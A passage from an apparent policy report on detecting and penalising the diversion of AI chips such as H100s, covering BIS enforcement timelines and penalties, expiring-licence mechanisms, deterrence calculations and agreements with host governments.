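| Suspicion | 2019 | two months to two years after the diversion begins | about three days |
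| Confirmation | about six years | weeks if the buyer cooperates; 60 days or more if not | two days to two weeks |
| Decision | 12 days to a finding, then 15 months to a referral | days to about two years | days, if the licence already states the penalty |
| Effect | no Security Council action by December 2026 | immediate for new orders, none for delivered chips | the same |

For chips, the decision could be much faster than it is. In the smuggling cases where the date of the first known suspicion is public, seven to 30 months passed between that suspicion and a criminal charge, and the Inspector General found that even watch-list entries came late. Suppose 1,000 H100s are diverted, an officer discovers three months later that they are missing, and the buyer then blocks a follow-up visit. BIS's policy allows 120 days before it starts an Entity List procedure, which would bring the total to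 seven months. On the faster assumptions, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would have finished after five months.

The Belfer Center paper cites the Iraq war, which followed mistaken conclusions about Iraq's weapons, as a reason to get the facts right before enforcement. Mistakes about chips are much easier to correct. BIS could suspend deliveries to a buyer as soon as chips went missing without explanation, lift the suspension if the chips turned up, and keep fines and prosecutions for confirmed cases.

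### Penalties

BIS can already act quickly on future sales. It can refuse a licence, put a company on its internal watch list, or issue a temporary denial order, which bars a party from American exports for up to 180 days without waiting for a conviction. Placement on the Entity List lasts longer but takes more time. BIS added 142 names to the list in 2025, before new listings stalled that October.

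The Bureau of Industry and Security reports a sharp rise in penalties:

| Calendar year | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties | $10 million | $108 million |
| Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution | $6 million | $216 million |
| Indictments | 112 | 162 |

In fiscal 2025 the bureau also recorded 705 detentions, 232 seizures and 29 denial orders against convicted parties. Courts convicted 65 people and companies and imposed prison sentences totaling 2,668 months, an average of almost three and a half years per conviction.

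These figures are weak evidence about chips because they cover all controlled goods. The convictions include cases about guns sent to Mexico and aircraft parts sent to Venezuela. Most of the rise in civil penalties comes from one settlement, in which Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, paid $95 million for sales to listed parties in China. Without it, the 2025 total would have been about $13 million. In February 2026 BIS imposed a $252 million penalty on Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment. Large fines should deter companies like these, which have assets and a reputation to protect, but they are less of a threat to shell companies.

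### Chips that have already arrived

Authorities can recover diverted chips that are still in a cooperating country, as American agents did in Operation Gatekeeper. Once a server reaches a data centre in China, recovery depends on the Chinese government, which wants the computing power. The IAEA has the same difficulty in Iran, where it cannot remove uranium without the government's consent.

Denying spare parts would do little to disable diverted chips. At the replacement rate in the supercomputing study (0.45% a year), a stock of 1,000 chips would lose about five in its first year. Even at ten times that rate, more than 950 would still be working after a year.

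Ending software support would hurt the holder more, but slowly, because chips keep running on the software they already have and smugglers can copy updates from a lawful customer. Over time, the holder might have trouble running new kinds of models, fixing security holes or getting help with a large cluster that keeps crashing.

Cutting off new chips would do the most damage because diverted chips, unlike plutonium, quickly lose their competitive value. If world capacity keeps growing at its present rate, a stock that stops growing will have only 9% of its original share of the world's computing power after two years. The cutoff works only if it applies to the final user, who could otherwise replace a blocked intermediary with a new shell company.

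### Disabling chips remotely

Chips could also be designed so that the manufacturer can disable them after a diversion. The simplest method is a signed "off" command, but a smuggler can avoid it by keeping the chip offline. A more robust method is an expiring digital licence, which the chip needs in order to work and which the manufacturer does not renew if the chip goes missing. A chip kept offline would still stop working when its licence ran out.

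If permits last 90 days, smugglers who stole 1,000 H100s just after a renewal could perform at most about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations at 35% utilisation before the permits expired, roughly a quarter of what a run of 10²⁵ operations needs. Apart from physical destruction, expiring permits are the only measure discussed here that would stop chips already in a country that refuses to cooperate.

There are serious objections to a mechanism that lets the manufacturer stop a chip. Hackers could use it to shut down lawful data centres, and a faulty renewal server might do the same by accident. Foreign governments would have to trust Washington not to withhold permits during an unrelated dispute. Nvidia has ruled out kill switches, and the Chip Security Act would not require them. A government laboratory might find a way to remove the mechanism, and older chips may lack the hardware to support it securely.

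Expiring licences are therefore a poor requirement for every chip sold worldwide. They make more sense as a condition for large shipments to places where BIS could not otherwise act. The permits would be long and include a reserve period in case a server fails. Buyers who object could order fewer chips or accept frequent inspections instead.

### Whether imperfect detection is worth having

Export controls meant to slow a rival have some value even if many diversions are missed, because smuggled chips cost more, arrive later and come without support. But if the aim is to prevent the harm a single powerful model could do, catching nine hidden clusters out of ten may be a failure if the tenth trains that model. The draft treaty on superintelligence has this problem because it is meant to stop development everywhere.

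A diversion of 1,000 chips is small compared with China's total stock but enough for a training run of 10²⁵ operations. If China has 1.5 million H100-equivalents and its stock grows as fast as the world's, another 1,000 would put that growth about five hours ahead, and another 100,000 about three weeks ahead.

The right standard depends on who gets the chips. China can already assemble far larger clusters from chips it holds lawfully or makes itself, so 1,000 more add little to what it can do. But they might make such training possible for the first time for North Korea, or for a private group with almost no computing power. BIS should therefore want a much higher chance of detecting small diversions to such users than to China.

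Both standards also depend on deterrence. A rational smuggler is deterred when

probability of being caught × penalty > gain

Suppose a broker buys 1,000 H100s for $31 million and resells them in China for a profit of 30%, or $9.3 million. US law caps the civil penalty at twice the value of the transaction, here $62 million, so the broker is deterred if the chance of being caught exceeds 15%. If the broker used five shipments and BIS picked its checks from a well-chosen pool of 5,000 shipments, the chance would be 16%, just enough to deter. If BIS picked at random from all exports to China and Hong Kong, the chance would be 0.05%, and the penalty would have to be about $19 billion to deter the broker.

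The threat of prison makes the condition easier to meet, and the Super Micro defendants face up to 20 years. The condition is harder to meet when the violator is a shell company with no assets or a broker beyond the reach of American courts.

The Chinese company that ends up with the chips gains computing power it can't buy lawfully, and it may never pay an American fine. The main threat to it is losing future supply, which matters only if it has some lawful supply to lose. Licensed H200 sales could therefore give BIS some leverage over Chinese buyers that a complete ban would not. This is an argument for licensing only if BIS cuts off the buyers it catches.

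A government may gain so much from diversion that no realistic penalty would outweigh it. According to the Belfer Center paper, safeguards deter only if states expect enforcement to follow detection, and the long delay before Iran was referred makes that hard to believe. Still, North Korea is the only member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to break its commitments and then acquire nuclear weapons.

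### What host governments agree to

The nuclear system requires more of governments than export controls do, and gives them more in return. A state that accepts checks on all its nuclear material can see the IAEA's conclusions about other countries, which reduces its own reason to build a bomb. American export law gives Malaysia no such assurance about its neighbours. Malaysia gets the chips and the data centre business, so its government has little reason to look hard for diversions that mainly worry the US government.

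Agreements with host governments could change this. In 2025 the United States concluded technology partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these include commitments to keep chip exports consistent with American national security, under "strong security conditions", but its annual report does not list the conditions. The bureau also reports trade agreements in which several countries promise to align their export controls with American ones and cooperate on enforcement.

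A host government could use powers that BIS lacks abroad. Its police can enter a warehouse without the owner's permission, its customs service can stop chips at the border, and its courts can order a company to return them. It could also require every data centre in the country to declare its chips, including those that arrived without an American licence. A promise to protect American technology does not by itself commit a government to any of this, so an agreement would need to specify how much notice inspectors give, which chips the government must declare and what happens if some go missing.

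The government itself might also tolerate a diversion or take part in one, and Washington might be reluctant to punish a military partner that spends billions on American chips. Shipping in instalments would reduce both risks. If the United States sold 100,000 chips in eight quarterly batches and released each batch only after a clean count of the earlier ones, a breach found after the second batch would leave 75,000 chips that BIS could still withhold.
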